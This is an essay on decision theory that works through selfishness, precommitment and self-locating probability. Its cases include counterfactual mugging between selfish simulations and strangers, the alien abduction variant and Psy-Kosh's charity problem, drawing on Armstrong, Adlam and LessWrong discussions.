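Neither version of Jack cares about Roger when Jack and Roger both exist. The versions differ only in whether Jack cares about the world where Roger exists alone. Armstrong calls indifference to that world physical selfishness, because it fits the view that a person survives only where his body does. He calls concern for the lone duplicate psychological selfishness. A psychologically selfish person would willingly use a teleporter that scans him, destroys him and builds an exact copy somewhere else, but a physically selfish person might refuse.

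In the forum discussion, Armstrong argued that it is pointless to ask which Jack is truly selfish, because most of us have only had one future self to look after, and the two kinds of selfishness coincide in that case. A commenter replied that two ways of extending a concept can agree on familiar cases without being equally good. For example, people who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may disagree about the first penguin they see, and there may still be a best answer. That is a fair point, but it doesn't tell us which Jack has the better claim to being selfish.

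The choice affects how a selfish person evaluates Omega's offer. If heads and tails create different people, two people who hear "tails" could both truthfully say they care only about themselves, yet the psychologically selfish one would give full weight to the prizewinner in the other branch and the physically selfish one would give that prizewinner none.

### Selfish people who do not know who they are

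Armstrong also claimed on the forum that precommitment, or UDT, makes selfish agents who don't know who they are act like agents who care about their copies. For example, suppose the egoist who is about to be copied has an even chance of becoming either copy. Committing to give away the two units is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to it, and committing to keep the one unit is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Someone who cared about both copies equally would value these policies at 2 and 1, and so would rank them the same way.

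More generally, a selfish agent with an equal chance of being any of n copies expects to receive 1/n of whatever they gain together. If n is fixed, the policy that is best for the agent is also best for the group. If n depends on the coin, dividing by n turns the total into an average, which can lower the price the agent will pay for a ticket from 2/3 to 1/2.

The agents still do not care about each other. Once the chooser knows that it is the chooser, it wants to keep the one unit, and only a commitment prevents it from doing so. In the paper, Armstrong does not apply the commitment principle to selfish copies, because their preferences differ and the principle exempts such copies. He derives the prices for selfish people from the third principle, irrelevant inside details. A physically selfish person's expected utilities are half those of the altruist who adds utilities, and rescaling a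 utility function does not affect decisions, so the two should choose alike.

A causal decision theorist could object that this principle assumes EDT without saying so, since each buyer has to treat the other's choice as correlated with her own. Armstrong replies that selfish agents could see the principle as a deal they would all like everyone to follow. That may well be true of agents who don't yet know their positions, but it is less clear why someone who cares about nobody else should keep to the deal once she knows it will cost her money.

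To deal with agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe in it, their actions make it true. Suppose two selfish copies play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. If they believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, and the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises its expected utility given that linking. A common ancestor of the two agents would want both to follow this theory, but once they have separated, neither has a reason to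 adopt it from a causal standpoint.

The effect of mutual concern can be enormous. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither. A thirder is almost certain that the universe is the larger one, and he will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion of them. A philosopher who cares about the total winnings of his copies should accept those odds, since so many copies win if he is right. A selfish one gains only his own winnings and should bet at even odds. (This philosopher is selfish in the psychological sense.)

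### When an agent learns its name

Some selfish agents reverse their bets when they find out who they are. One critic in the Jack and Roger discussion imagined a person who values only his own happiness, averaged over everyone he might be. Before he knows his name, he averages Jack's and Roger's happiness in the tails world and pays at most 1/2. Once he learns his name, he rules out the world in which only the other man exists and pays up to 2/3. So he refuses a ticket at 60 cents before he learns his name, although he knows he will want it afterward, whichever name it is.

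The critic allowed that a UDT agent sometimes accepts a loss so that a counterfactual self can gain more, but in this case nobody gains, because Jack and Roger would both rather have bought the ticket. Armstrong answered that the person's utility function is incoherent. It treats a coin toss between "only Jack exists" and "only Roger exists" as a full loss for him, but counts only one of those outcomes once he knows his name. A psychologically selfish Jack avoids the reversal by still caring about the Roger who exists alone, so his limit stays at 1/2. The critic maintained that the averaging rule is an intuitively reasonable account of selfishness, which makes its failure worth knowing about.

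In another exchange, Armstrong accepted that a selfish agent does reverse itself. The machine puts its first person in Room 1 and, after tails, a second in Room 2. This time the ticket pays $1 on heads, costs 60 cents, and goes on offer only to the person in Room 1. Before Beauty knows her room, she reckons that after heads she would certainly gain 40 cents, while after tails she has only an even chance of being the one who loses 60:

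½ × $0.40 − ½ × ½ × $0.60 = $0.05

She would like to commit to buying. On learning that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the person in Room 2, so she counts the whole loss after tails:

½ × $0.40 − ½ × $0.60 = −$0.10

Now she would rather not buy, because the news about her room changes what she values. She is like someone who would have promised to pay Omega but no longer wants to.

If she averages only over people who share all her evidence, she can end up ignoring that evidence when she prices a bet. Suppose someone tosses a coin, truthfully tells 99 people how it landed, and tells one other person the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads ought to be worth nearly 99 cents to you. Now take an agent that averages over the people who heard "heads". If they each buy the ticket for x dollars, they gain 1 − x on average if the coin landed heads and lose x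 if it landed tails. The agent therefore pays at most 50 cents, as if it had heard nothing. Armstrong replied that such an agent must also take into account how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin landed heads. That would fix the price, but it reintroduces something very like the probabilities the theory was meant to avoid.

### Are self-locating probabilities more than a record of what we care about?

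Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems. An EDT agent who is a halfer generally makes the same decisions as a CDT agent who is a thirder, so we can't infer an agent's probabilities from its bets unless we already know its decision theory.

Manfred, a commenter on the forum, objected that probabilities have a meaning apart from bets because they encode what someone knows about events. If Beauty wakes up and wonders whether it is Monday, she can check the internet, and her probability describes what she should expect to see. Two people with different information about a coin might pay the same price for a bet on it because they want different things, but nobody would conclude that their information was meaningless. Armstrong replied that a halfer and a thirder can share all their information and still disagree. He also doubted that "what I expect to see" is always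 clear. For example, if two identical copies of you are about to be merged, it is unclear whether you have a 50% chance of dying.

Manfred granted that counting people can be arbitrary. If a mind runs on thick enough wires, the wires could be split lengthwise to make two working minds, and it is hard to say whether there were already two before the split. But he held that agents with indexical preferences sometimes need self-locating probabilities to work out which policy they prefer. This seems right for the egoist who is about to be copied. Its commitment to give away the two units was worth 1 only because it gave itself an even chance of being the copy that receives them. If it had put that chance at 20%, it would have preferred a commitment to keep the one unit.

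Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that in some cases choosing a number like that 50% is itself a decision about whom to care about. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially about where you are in time. A biological process determined when you woke, and an outsider could estimate that time as well as you can. By contrast, your uncertainty is purely self-locating if someone makes an exact duplicate of you and neither of you can tell which is which. All the physical facts are settled, and no process placed "you" in one body rather than the other.

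In a pure case, Adlam points out, even a selfish person can't choose a strategy that favours herself, since everyone in her position will choose the same way. She can only decide how much each person's winnings should count. If she gives the person in position i a weight of cᵢ, her best strategy maximises the sum of cᵢ × (winnings at i). She would bet the same way if her credence in being at i were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Her choice of weights therefore fully determines how she should bet, and evidence has no further role. Adlam concludes that practical rationality can't require any particular credences in such cases, because it doesn't determine whom we should care about.

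In one of Adlam's examples, five copies receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random while unconscious. For a year, each gets food in proportion to her number. On waking, each must bet on her own number before she can learn anything about her size. If all the copies count equally, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. If they count in proportion to their mass, and the copy with the number 10 is more than twice as heavy as a copy with the number 1, they should bet on 10. Adlam also gives a more natural case than weighting people by mass. Some physical theories imply that many brains with experiences just like yours form by chance and last only a moment. You might reasonably decide not to care what they win, since they can't spend it, and then bet as if you were certain not to be one of them.

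Adlam extends the argument to different moments in one person's life, citing Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality. On that view, what is rational for a person at a moment depends only on her state at that moment. If nobody has to maximise the winnings of a group of duplicates, then nobody has to maximise her total winnings across all her wakings merely because we describe those wakings as one person's.

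This is a serious challenge to Manfred, because Adlam makes a similar point about truth. Before we can call a credence a good guide to true beliefs, we have to say for whom it is a good guide, and in a pure case that already fixes the answer. A duplicate also can't test her credence by looking outside many times, because anything that let us follow her from one trial to the next would also let us tell her apart from the others. The challenge applies less to Manfred's own example, Sleeping Beauty, because her uncertainty is partly about a coin and Adlam's article sets such mixed cases aside.

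In the version of Omega's offer with one simulation, the coin decides whether the listener is the simulation or the real person, so her uncertainty isn't pure, and the probability of 1/2 is as objective as the coin. If Omega runs k simulations after heads, a listener's uncertainty about which one she might be is pure, and on Adlam's view she may divide the probability of heads among them as she likes. How she divides it makes no difference to a halfer's decision, because each simulation that pays adds the same $10,000/k to the expected prize.

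## Which reasons to pay remain when the agents do not care about each other?

The reasons to pay Omega are commitment, the chance of being a simulation, and concern for the winner. If the agents do not care about each other, some of these should drop out, and which ones depends on how we write the indifference into the story. The four versions below do this differently, but all keep the stakes of *Counterfactual Mugging* and have agents who each want money only for themselves.

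### The selfish simulation

Mira learns about Omega's game before the toss. If the coin lands heads, Omega will run one simulation of her and tell it that the coin landed tails. The simulation wants money only for itself, and it can't spend the prize.

Before the toss, Mira doesn't know whether she will win the prize or hear "tails". She cares about both people because she will be one of them. If she can make a promise that also binds the simulation, the promise is worth the same $4,950 to her as in the original problem. But whoever then hears "tails" has an even chance of being the simulation, which gains nothing by paying, so paying is worth −$50 to the listener.

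The chance of being a simulation therefore gives the listener no reason to pay. Concern for the winner gives her no reason either, provided that we apply the stipulation to the real Mira as well as to the simulation. Once she has heard "tails", she must be indifferent to the Mira who would have won after heads, like Dai's agent whose concern narrows with each observation. The only thing that still favours paying is that Mira wanted to commit to it before the toss.

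Thinking that her choice influences both her own act and the prediction of it doesn't give the listener a reason to pay. Cooper and colleagues attribute this double influence to theories on which an agent chooses what its reasoning will output. They contrast these theories with the simulation argument, in which the agent influences either the act or the prediction, depending on whether it is the real agent or the simulation. On either view, the $10,000 goes to somebody the listener doesn't care about, so influencing the prediction is worth nothing to her.

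Mira could make her promise effective with a contract like Nesov's, under which she forfeits some money if she refuses to pay. Paying costs the listener $50 on average, and refusing costs her half the forfeit, so any forfeit above $100 is enough to make her pay. The contract also works on the simulation, even though it has no money to lose, because it can't rule out being the real Mira. If it knew it was a simulation, it would have no reason either to pay or to refuse. Mira's commitment therefore depends on the listener's uncertainty, though that uncertainty alone would not lead anyone to pay.

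### Two strangers

Now suppose there is no simulation. Mira and Tom have never met and will never deal with each other. The coin flip determines which of them Omega asks for $100. If that person pays, Omega gives $10,000 to the other.

Before the toss, the two agents could sign an agreement that whichever one Omega asks will pay. Each would have an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $100, so the agreement would be worth $4,950 to each.

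Mira can't get this by committing alone. If she commits to paying and Tom does not, she loses $100 when the coin picks her and wins nothing when it picks Tom, because he keeps his money. On average, her commitment costs her $50 and gains him $5,000.

| | Tom commits | Tom does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| Mira commits | $4,950 each | Mira −$50, Tom $5,000 |
| Mira does not commit | Mira $5,000, Tom −$50 | $0 each |

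Whatever Tom does, Mira is $50 better off without a commitment, and the same is true of him. If neither commits, they end up with nothing, although each could have had an expected $4,950 if both had committed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mira did not face one in the simulation story because she could have turned out to be either the person who pays or the person who wins.

A conditional promise would solve the problem for two selfish people who can talk. Mira promises to pay if Tom has made the same promise. She risks nothing if he declines, and if he accepts, each of them can expect $4,950, so he should accept. They still need somebody to enforce the promises, because the one the coin picks will want to back out.

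Omega could partly replace a conversation by telling the person it asks what the other would have done. A blog post, *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), describes a two-person case like this, in which God decides who is rich and who is poor, and each gives if the other would have given. Suppose Mira's policy, at Omega's stakes, is to pay people who have the same policy and people who would pay anyone. Compared with always refusing, this gains her $4,950 on average if Tom has the same policy, costs her $50 on average if he would pay anyone, and makes no difference if he always refuses. Before the toss, she should therefore prefer this policy to always refusing if more than one person has it for every 99 who would pay anyone. But once the coin has picked her, following the policy means giving up $100 for nothing, even if Tom would have paid.

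Mira might also see her commitment as evidence that Tom has committed too, if he thinks much as she does. Each percentage point this adds to the probability that he commits is worth 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 to her, which is what a one-sided commitment costs. An EDT Mira should therefore commit, even with no agreement, if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point, but a CDT Mira should not, because her decision has no effect on his.

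### The alien abduction

A LessWrong post from September 2010 describes a grimmer case with the same structure. Omega kidnaps you and an alien, then tosses a coin to decide which of you chooses what happens. You get the choice. Either the alien dies and you go home, or you lose an arm and you both go home. Omega is perfectly reliable and hides nothing, and afterwards it wipes the survivors' memories and leaves. You don't know what the alien values, where it lives or what it would have chosen in your place.

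These details rule out several motives for paying. Nobody will remember your choice, so you have no reputation to protect and no guilt to fear. You also know so little about the alien that your choice is hardly evidence of what it would have done.

The poster had at first thought counterfactual mugging was about this, but said in the post that that interpretation was incorrect. Another forum member had pointed out that the story is a prisoner's dilemma in which chance forces one player to cooperate, because the captive who loses the toss can't harm the other.

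The arithmetic supports the comparison. Suppose the alien would have had the same choice between its own arm (or whatever it has) and your life. Call the cost of losing an arm A and the cost of dying D, where D is larger. Before the toss, your prospects depend on what each of you would do with the choice:

- If both of you would give up an arm, you expect to lose A/2.
- If both of you would let the other die, you expect to lose D/2.
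- If you would let the alien die and it would give up an arm for you, you lose nothing.
- If you would give up an arm and the alien would let you die, you expect to lose (A + D)/2.

Letting the alien die saves you A/2 whatever it would have done, but you would both do better if you were both willing to give up an arm. With A at $100 and D at $10,000, the four results are −$50, −$5,000, $0 and −$5,050, which are Mira's figures from the table above with $5,000 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome can't change which choice is best, so the two stories are the same problem for a selfish agent. Most people would probably react to them differently, since one involves denying a stranger a windfall and the other letting somebody die.

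One commenter objected that the story contains no counterfactual decision. Another agreed, and said that it would become a counterfactual mugging only if Omega also told you that the alien would have decided exactly as you do. This addition rules out the two outcomes in which you and the alien decide differently. Judged from before the toss, giving up the arm is then better, because the expected loss is A/2 rather than D/2. After the toss, you would still lose an arm and gain nothing.

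A third commenter accepted the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma only if you accept updateless decision-making. The condition matters because the figures above average over both results of the toss. Once someone has won the toss and updated on it, the alien's strategy can't affect her, and she only has to choose between her arm and the alien's life. A commenter also complained that Omega does no predicting in this story, and that "a random truthful jerk" would be a less misleading name for it.

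One participant proposed a different game, in which Omega tosses a coin and has you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of yourself who saw the other result. This led to an argument about timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory that an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the computation that it and its copies run. Somebody remarked that a timeless agent would pay in counterfactual mugging if you explicitly made it care about the counterfactual world. Someone replied that making one decision theory imitate another by changing the agent's utility function isn't interesting. That seems right if the aim is to separate the reasons for paying, since an agent that pays only once we make it care about the other branch is paying out of concern for that branch.

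### Strangers who could not have agreed to anything

Mira and Tom could have signed an agreement before the coin toss. Suppose instead that Omega tosses the coin first, then creates them both as adults who understand the game, and immediately tells each of them which role the coin assigned. Neither existed before the toss, so neither could have made a promise then.

If Omega asks Mira to pay, she knows that doing so will cost her $100 and that the $10,000 will go to Tom. Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse, even if she and Tom are exact duplicates. Her paying would then be excellent evidence that Tom would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, but it didn't.

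A selfish UDT agent also refuses to pay if her policy governs only what she does, even though UDT ignores the news about roles. In that case, a policy of paying when asked is worth −$50 to Mira by the earlier probabilities. The policy is worth $4,950 only if the same decision also determines what Tom would have done. Nesov's problem doesn't need this extra assumption, because the person who pays after tails and the person who wins after heads share a single policy.

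A commenter on *SUDT: a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, a post about a simplified form of UDT, also thought that such a theory can't settle counterfactual mugging by itself. He argued that the answer depends on the agent's utility function: paying seems reasonable if the agent cares about its analogues in other possible worlds, and refusing seems reasonable if it thinks they "still aren't me". He suggested that the theory may need a rule for selecting utility functions, such as a "veil of ignorance" about who the decider is, or a ban on self-interested terms.

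The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The blog post about charity also makes the connection to Rawls. Behind such a veil, Mira and Tom would have agreed that whoever Omega asks should pay. They never actually made that agreement, so Mira's reason to pay is one of fairness. A person can act on such a reason without having promised anything or being fond of Tom. But the agents in these versions want only money for themselves, and Mira gets none by being fair.

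Even the imagined agreement depends on how Omega creates people. If Mira and Tom would have existed whichever way the coin landed, each could have had the other's role. If instead Omega creates one pair of people after heads and a different pair after tails, and Mira is the one who pays in the tails pair, she could never have been a winner. If she is also physically selfish, and so indifferent to worlds without her, she would not have joined any agreement.

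One LessWrong commenter wrote that two copies who care only about worlds they exist in have an ordinary conflict of values, which they could resolve by bargaining. But strangers who learn their roles as soon as they exist have no chance to bargain. Another idea from the forum is that agents who know each other's source code might adopt a compromise between their preferences without ever meeting, much like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. This again requires a link between the two decisions, and Mira would have to adopt the compromise already knowing that it costs her $100.

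### Strangers who choose before they know their roles

Finally, suppose that Omega again creates Mira and Tom after the toss, but keeps their roles secret at first. It asks each separately, "If it turns out that you are the one I ask for money, will you pay?" It holds them to their answers and then reveals the roles. When they answer, each has an even chance of being the one who pays or the one who wins. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because the coin doesn't affect how many people there are.

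If Tom's answer is independent of Mira's, self-interest favours saying no. Her answer determines only what happens if she is the one who pays, and in that case the prize goes to Tom. She would gladly risk $100 for an equal chance of $10,000, but saying yes doesn't get her that bet. It costs her $50 on average whatever Tom says, exactly as a one-sided commitment did when they had time to make one.

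If Mira and Tom are duplicates who are certain to answer alike, the expected payoff is $4,950 if they say "yes" and nothing if they say "no". An EDT agent therefore says yes, while a CDT agent says no because Mira's answer doesn't cause Tom's. Armstrong would have them adopt a self-confirming linking, since if both believe they will answer alike, both say yes and the belief comes true. So in this story, uncertainty about one's role gives a selfish agent a reason to pay only if the answers are linked.

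A small change to the rules makes the link unnecessary. Let Omega pick one of the two answers at random and apply it to whichever of them has to decide about the payment. Mira's answer then counts half the time, and when it does count she is as likely to be the winner as the payer:

0.5 × (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) = $2,475

She gains this by saying yes, whatever Tom says. A selfish CDT agent can say yes on these terms without an earlier self, a simulation or trust in Tom. Her uncertainty can give her a selfish reason to say yes because she may receive the prize herself, as in the story where Bill disguises himself as Omega.

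The result doesn't depend much on the exact probability. Suppose Omega tosses no coin and makes two duplicates, one to pay and one to win. Adlam would regard each duplicate's uncertainty as purely self-locating, and so would not require her to have any particular credence. But under the rule that picks an answer at random, Mira should still say yes unless her credence in being the payer is above 100/101, or about 99%.

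When Omega reveals the roles, the agent who has to pay will wish she had said no. Her answer was itself a commitment, made after the toss but before she knew her role.

| Version | Is there an earlier self? | Is the asked agent unsure who it is? | Value of paying when asked | Which reason to pay survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selfish simulation | Yes, and she could become the payer or the winner | Yes | −$50 | Precommitment |
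| Two strangers | Yes, one for each stranger | No | −$100 | A mutual agreement, if they made one |
| Strangers created after the toss and told their roles | No | No | −$100 | None for an agent that wants only money |
| Strangers who choose before learning their roles | No | Yes | −$50 if the answers are independent, $4,950 if they always match | Self-interest, if something links the answers |

### One-sided and mutual commitment

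Splitting the agent into two strangers removes the payer's concern for the winner, but it also removes the payer's own gain from committing. If paying Omega still seems right after the split, concern can't be the explanation, but the split is not a clean test of whether commitment is the real reason to pay. In Nesov's problem, one person can make a promise that covers both results of the toss, and she needs nobody's cooperation to profit from it. Once the payer and the winner are different people, a promise by one of them enriches the other. The expected value of committing alone falls from $4,950 for the single agent to −$50 for Tom, and the $5,000 difference is Mira's expected winnings, which now depend on Tom.

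For this reason, we can learn little about precommitment from a refusal to pay in the strangers' version. Mira may believe that she should do whatever she would have committed to beforehand and still refuse, because she would not have committed on her own. A decision to pay is also hard to interpret, because she may be thinking of fairness or of an agreement she imagines Tom would have joined. Neither is involved when someone makes a promise that affects only her own future.

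The commitment stays one-sided only if a single earlier person could become either of two agents who are indifferent to each other. The selfish simulation works this way, but the same can be done without a simulation. Suppose Omega duplicates Mira, and the coin then decides which duplicate Omega asks for $100 and which gets the $10,000. Before the duplication, a promise that binds both duplicates is worth $4,950 to Mira if she has an even chance of becoming either. Afterwards, the duplicate whom Omega asks to pay is as indifferent to the other as she would be to Tom, but she is bound by a promise that one person made alone.

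### What can still be said against the selfish simulation

The selfish simulation is a better test than any version with strangers, but its result depends on when Omega collects its information. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent sees no gain in committing later. Similarly, Omega might build its simulation from a scan of the newborn Mira and have it live through her whole life, including the morning she makes her promise. The real Mira's promise then has no effect on what the simulation does. A CDT agent therefore values the promise at −$50, so precommitment, like the other reasons, no longer supports paying.

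If Mira is an EDT agent, she would still make the promise, because her promise is good evidence that the simulated Mira makes it too. She might be the simulated Mira, who will gain nothing. This possibility lowers the value of promising, but it is still $3,300 if she is a thirder and $2,450 if she is a halfer.

Even if Omega scans Mira after she has promised, it isn't obvious whom she should expect to become. After heads, the real Mira and the simulation both remember making the promise. If she thinks she has an even chance of continuing as either, promising is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450. If Omega runs k simulations and she thinks she is equally likely to continue as any of her successors after heads, promising is worth $5,000/(k + 1) − $50, which falls to zero at 99 simulations. If she is certain that she will continue in her own body, promising is worth the full $4,950.

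Another objection is that listeners might be able to tell whether they are simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers two versions of it. The first is that consciousness can't be simulated, and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. The second is that a capable agent could always expose the simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment. The paper holds that the first doesn't apply to the AI agents it discusses. It takes the second seriously, but argues that under certain conditions we should expect simulations that agents can't detect. The selfish Mira wants to refuse whether she is sure that she is real or unsure. Being sure only raises her cost of paying from an expected $50 to $100. The earlier promise keeps its value as long as Omega can predict her some other way.

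Mira could also commit by making her successors care about each other, but this would spoil the test. One forum writer observed that a simulation needn't care about the person outside, but that a rational agent would modify itself so that identical versions of it do care about each other. If Mira did this before the scan, she would only have to make each successor value another's dollar at a little more than one cent. They would then pay without any contract, but out of concern for each other, which is the motive the story was meant to exclude. The selfish simulation isolates precommitment only if Mira binds her successors by a penalty or a fixed rule and leaves their preferences alone.

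The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a selfish listener who pays because the earlier Mira would have committed to it is serving somebody else's aims. In Nesov's problem, the person who hears "tails" can want exactly what she wanted before the toss and differ from her earlier self only in what she knows. She can then pay in pursuit of her own aims, judged by her earlier probabilities. The selfish listener differs from the earlier Mira in what she wants as well as in what she knows, because she no longer cares about the winner.

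Under the rule from Nesov's thread, you should do what your past self would have committed to if she had known the game and shared your present preferences. This rule gives no clear answer here. If the listener's preference is "I want money for myself", an earlier Mira with that preference would have committed, because "myself" would have included whoever she became. If the preference is "I want money for the one who hears 'tails'", an earlier Mira who shared it would have valued the promise at −$50 and declined to make it. Somebody could therefore consistently pay Omega in the original problem because of what she would have promised, but refuse as the selfish listener.

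## Can planning ahead and deciding on the spot conflict when everyone knows who they are?

Psy-Kosh, a member of the LessWrong forum, devised a problem in which ten people share a goal and know exactly who they are, yet the plan they would agree on beforehand differs from the choice that later seems best to each of them. Unlike most of the conflicts so far between a plan and a later choice, this one involves no predictor, no copy, and no one who stops caring about the person she might have been.

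A post from December 2010, *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, restates it with a charity. The ten people want to help children in Africa. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads, the organiser picks one of them at random to be a "decider". After tails, the organiser picks nine. Each person learns whether she is a decider, but not what the others are, and each decider must answer yes or no. The answers determine how much the organiser gives to the charity:

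| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | – | $0 |

Suppose the ten discuss this before the toss. If they all plan to say yes, the charity can expect 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550. If they all plan to say no, it gets $700 for certain. Randomising doesn't help, because they might then disagree. So they should agree to say no.

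Now suppose you are in your room and learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 1/10 after heads and 9/10 after tails, so you should now put the probability of tails at 0.9. If all the deciders say yes, the expected donation is

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

which is better than $700. Every decider can do the same sum. If they all act on it, they all say yes, and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

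Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree here, because you know your own name and "I am a decider" is ordinary evidence that had an even chance of being false. The post asks which answer is right, and it doesn't accept the reply that UDT recommends saying no unless the reply also identifies the mistake in the other calculation.

### Why every decider expects more than the charity gets

The $910 is correct, and so is the average of $550 over all games. Several people who replied to the post thought the $550 average meant that the $910 must be a miscalculation. There are ten equally likely cases in which the coin lands heads, one for each possible decider, and ten equally likely cases in which it lands tails, one for each person left out. You are a decider in one of the heads cases and nine of the tails cases.

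| Your role | Heads cases | Tails cases | Average donation if deciders say yes | Average donation if deciders say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 1 | 9 | $910 | $700 |
| Not a decider | 9 | 1 | $190 | $700 |
| Not yet known | 10 | 10 | $550 | $700 |

If everyone follows a policy of saying yes, the charity gains $210 on average when you are a decider and loses $510 when you are not. Once you learn that you are a decider, you stop counting the loss. But someone always has to decide, and in the cases you have ruled out, other people would be following the same policy.

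The charity receives money even when you are not a decider, and the group's policy determines how much. One commenter left this out and valued a promise to say no at only $350, reasoning that you have a 50% chance of becoming a decider and that the promise is irrelevant otherwise. This reasoning is right only about the effect of your own answer.

Another comment describes a version in which the deciders hold rocks and you are an outsider who will answer for the whole group. You may first open one of the ten doors. If you pick a door at random and find a rock behind it, tails has probability 0.9 and you should say yes. If you find no rock, you should say no. This earns the charity 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805 on average, so the evidence is worth using. But suppose the door is opened by a host who knows where the rocks are and always reveals one. Seeing the rock is then no evidence about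 the coin, and you should say no. The ten people as a group are like the outsider with the host, because whoever answers has always learned that she is a decider.

### What a decider expects of the others

The $910 figure assumes that if you say yes, so will any other deciders. A CDT agent instead treats their answers as fixed, since her own answer has no effect on them. If she expects the others to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70. If she expects them to say no, saying yes is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10 and saying no is worth $700. If she thinks they will all say yes with probability r and otherwise all say no, saying yes is worth $10 + $900r and saying no is worth $700 − $630r, so she says yes when r is above about 45%.

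So a CDT agent who has agreed with the others to say no, and trusts them, does not want to break the agreement. Her judgement before the toss also matches her judgement after it. If she plans to say yes while everybody else plans to say no, the expected donation before the toss falls from $700 to $355. This loss of $345 is half the $690 she would expect to lose by saying yes once she knew she was a decider, because her answer matters only half the time. The ten people might still settle on the worse plan, but that would be a failure of coordination. One commenter compared the problem to meeting a friend at a pizzeria. If you notice a better one on the way, you should still go to the one you agreed on, because you would rather eat together.

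The conflict arises for agents who think their answers are correlated. Before the toss, an EDT agent who expects all the deciders to answer as she does prefers a policy of answering no, but afterwards she prefers to answer yes. In the game with many simulations, an EDT agent could avoid such a conflict by halfing. She can't do that here, because the only reasonable probability of tails for a decider is 0.9. So we can't blame the conflict on thirding or any other rule for self-locating belief.

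One participant argued that the problem is anthropic despite its name. He thought such problems are hard because an agent has to work out which other decision-makers are linked to it, not because of consciousness. In his view, ten people who are certain to answer alike might as well be copies. That seems right about their choices, but Psy-Kosh did remove the agents' uncertainty about which person they are.

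### Dividing the credit and dividing the money

One way to remove the conflict is to give each decider only her share of the credit. A commenter on the post supposed that the deciders split the donation equally and each pass on their part, which after tails is a ninth of the total. A decider then values yes at 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and no at 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Before the toss, the same shares are worth $55 and $70. No is worth more both times, because learning that she is a decider makes tails nine times as likely as heads, and dividing by nine cancels this.

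It is less clear why somebody who wants to help children should count this way, since the children receive the full $1,000 however many people helped to send it. A ninth is also not a good measure of one decider's influence under the original rules, because if the other eight say yes and she says no, the charity gets nothing.

The fraction would be accurate if the organiser picked one decider at random and acted on her answer alone. Each of the nine deciders after tails would then have a one-in-nine chance of being picked, so saying yes would contribute $110 on average and saying no would contribute $140. A CDT agent would therefore say no, whatever she expects the others to say. An EDT agent who expects everyone to answer alike would still value yes at $910, unless she learned that the organiser had picked her answer. A decider is nine times as likely to be picked after heads as after tails,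 so learning this would return the probability of tails to 1/2 and the expected value of yes to $550.

The other way is to give each decider a private payoff that depends on nobody else's answer. Suppose a decider who says yes receives $1,000 for herself after tails and $100 after heads, and one who says no receives $700. People who are not deciders get nothing. Before the toss, each person expects

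0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455

from planning to say yes, and 0.5 × $700 = $350 from planning to say no. A person who becomes a decider values the answers at $910 and $700, exactly twice as much. This time yes wins both before and after, and updating does no harm.

Selfishness alone does not produce this agreement. Suppose the organiser splits the original sums equally among the ten people instead of giving them to charity. Each person cares only about her own tenth, so they all want the total to be as large as possible. A policy of yes is worth $55 to each person before the toss and $91 to each decider afterwards, compared with $70 for no either time, so the conflict returns. The conflict depends on a common stake, which can come from a shared goal or a shared pot of money.

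| What each person wants | Yes or no before the toss | Yes or no as a decider | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest donation | $550 or $700 | $910 or $700 | Yes |
| The largest share of the credit | $55 or $70 | $110 or $140 | No |
| The largest private payoff | $455 or $350 | $910 or $700 | No |
| A tenth of a common pot | $55 or $70 | $91 or $70 | Yes |

The figures for deciders assume they all give the same answer. Armstrong similarly found in *Anthropic Decision Theory* that which bets copies should take depends on how they value each other's winnings.

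### Fallenstein's million people

Benja Fallenstein argues in *SUDT* that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging. The title stands for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory", a stripped-down theory that Fallenstein offers as a convenient way to write such problems down. It starts with a set of possible worlds ω, each with an earlier probability P(ω). An outcome function o(ω, π) gives the result in each world if people follow the policy π, and a utility function u values the results. The theory recommends the policy with the highest value of

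the sum over all worlds of P(ω) × u(o(ω, π))

As in UDT generally, observations never change P. The formula also has no term for whether a situation arises in a given world, so a world can count in favour of an act even if nobody performs that act there.

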